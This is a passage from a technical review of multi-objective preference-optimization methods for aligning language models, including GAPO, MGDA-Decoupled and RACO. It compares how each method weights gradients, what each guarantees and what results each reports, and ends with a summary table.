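| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

GAPO improves on MGDA mainly in harmlessness, although the scoring model still classifies 16% of GAPO's responses as harmful. The scores come from the same models used in training. To save memory, GAPO chooses the weights using only the last layer's gradients, so the guarantee of improving every objective doesn't cover the full network.

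*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) adapts the idea to DPO, where each objective has its own loss. It divides each gradient by its loss to choose the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a large loss and a small gradient gets more weight, because its loss can probably still fall a long way.

The method loses MGDA's guarantee in this second step. Suppose the losses are 0.8 and 0.4 and their gradients are (0.8, 0) and (−0.32, 0.24). Dividing each gradient by its loss gives two vectors of length 1, so the weights are equal. Combining the original gradients with these weights gives (0.24, 0.12), and a small step against this combined gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second. This example contradicts Vári-Kakas and colleagues' description of their method as finding a shared descent direction.

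On Gemma-2-2b, the method raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points over the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. It beat equal weights on all four objectives, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the overall gain was 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for gradients normalised by length. The objectives were helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. These overlap a lot, so Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives conflict more.

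*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that starts from weights the user chooses. RACO computes the weighted gradient and adds a correction toward directions that help the objective making the least progress. It caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose, so that a minor objective doesn't dominate.

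RACO's convergence theorem shows that any point where training settles is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. RACO therefore doesn't change the trade-off set by the weights, but it may still reach a better critical point, or a better model when training stops early. The convergence bound is $1/(1-c^2)$ times the bound without a correction, where $c$ is the correction's relative size, so the theorem doesn't predict faster training than with a plain weighted loss.

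In the summarization experiments, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one in 60% of the comparisons. RACO often improved both objectives, while the baselines mainly improved the one with more weight. Results on safety prompts were mixed, with GPT-5.1, acting as judge, preferring RACO's responses 79% of the time in one comparison and 43% in another. Chen and colleagues note that RACO sometimes gives up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness, and the judge put harmlessness first. A developer who requires a minimum level of harmlessness might also reject that tradeoff.

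### How the methods compare

None of these seven papers uses MOPO or PROSPER as a baseline, and their scores aren't comparable across papers because the models, reward models and prompts differ. Changing MOPO's target takes little compute because of MOD. MOD could also supply policies for weights chosen by multipliers, so a fair test would give both rules for choosing weights the same specialists.

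| Method | What the user specifies | What sets the weights | If the demand is unreachable | What is guaranteed | Cost of changing the demand | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOPO (Xiong and Singh) | importance, exponent $p$, target level | projection direction | approaches the nearest reward vector | distance for a mixture policy; nothing for the practical version | seven rounds of sampling | 7B |
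| PROSPER | criteria for each prompt | worst criterion for each prompt | same winner for any common level of at least one half | one of the trained policies is near the best, up to regression error | new training | 7B |
| Optimistic primal-dual | main objective and minimum levels | multipliers with a prediction | multipliers keep growing | last policy converges, up to an error for neural networks | new training | 7B |
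| Multi-Objective Preference Optimization | primary objective and a fraction of past win rates | multipliers | thresholds follow earlier policies | full analysis left open | new training | 1.3B |
| AMRP | rewards on a common scale | lag, variability and progress | no required level | none | new training | 8B |
| GAPO | objectives | gradients divided by their length | no required level | small steps improve every objective until none can | new training | 7B |
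| MGDA-Decoupled | comparisons for each objective | gradients divided by losses | no required level | none | new training | 2.6B |
| RACO | weights | user's weights plus a correction | no required level | settles at a critical point of the weighted loss | new training | 8B |
| Multi-objective GRPO | weights | fixed | no required level | none | new training | 14B |
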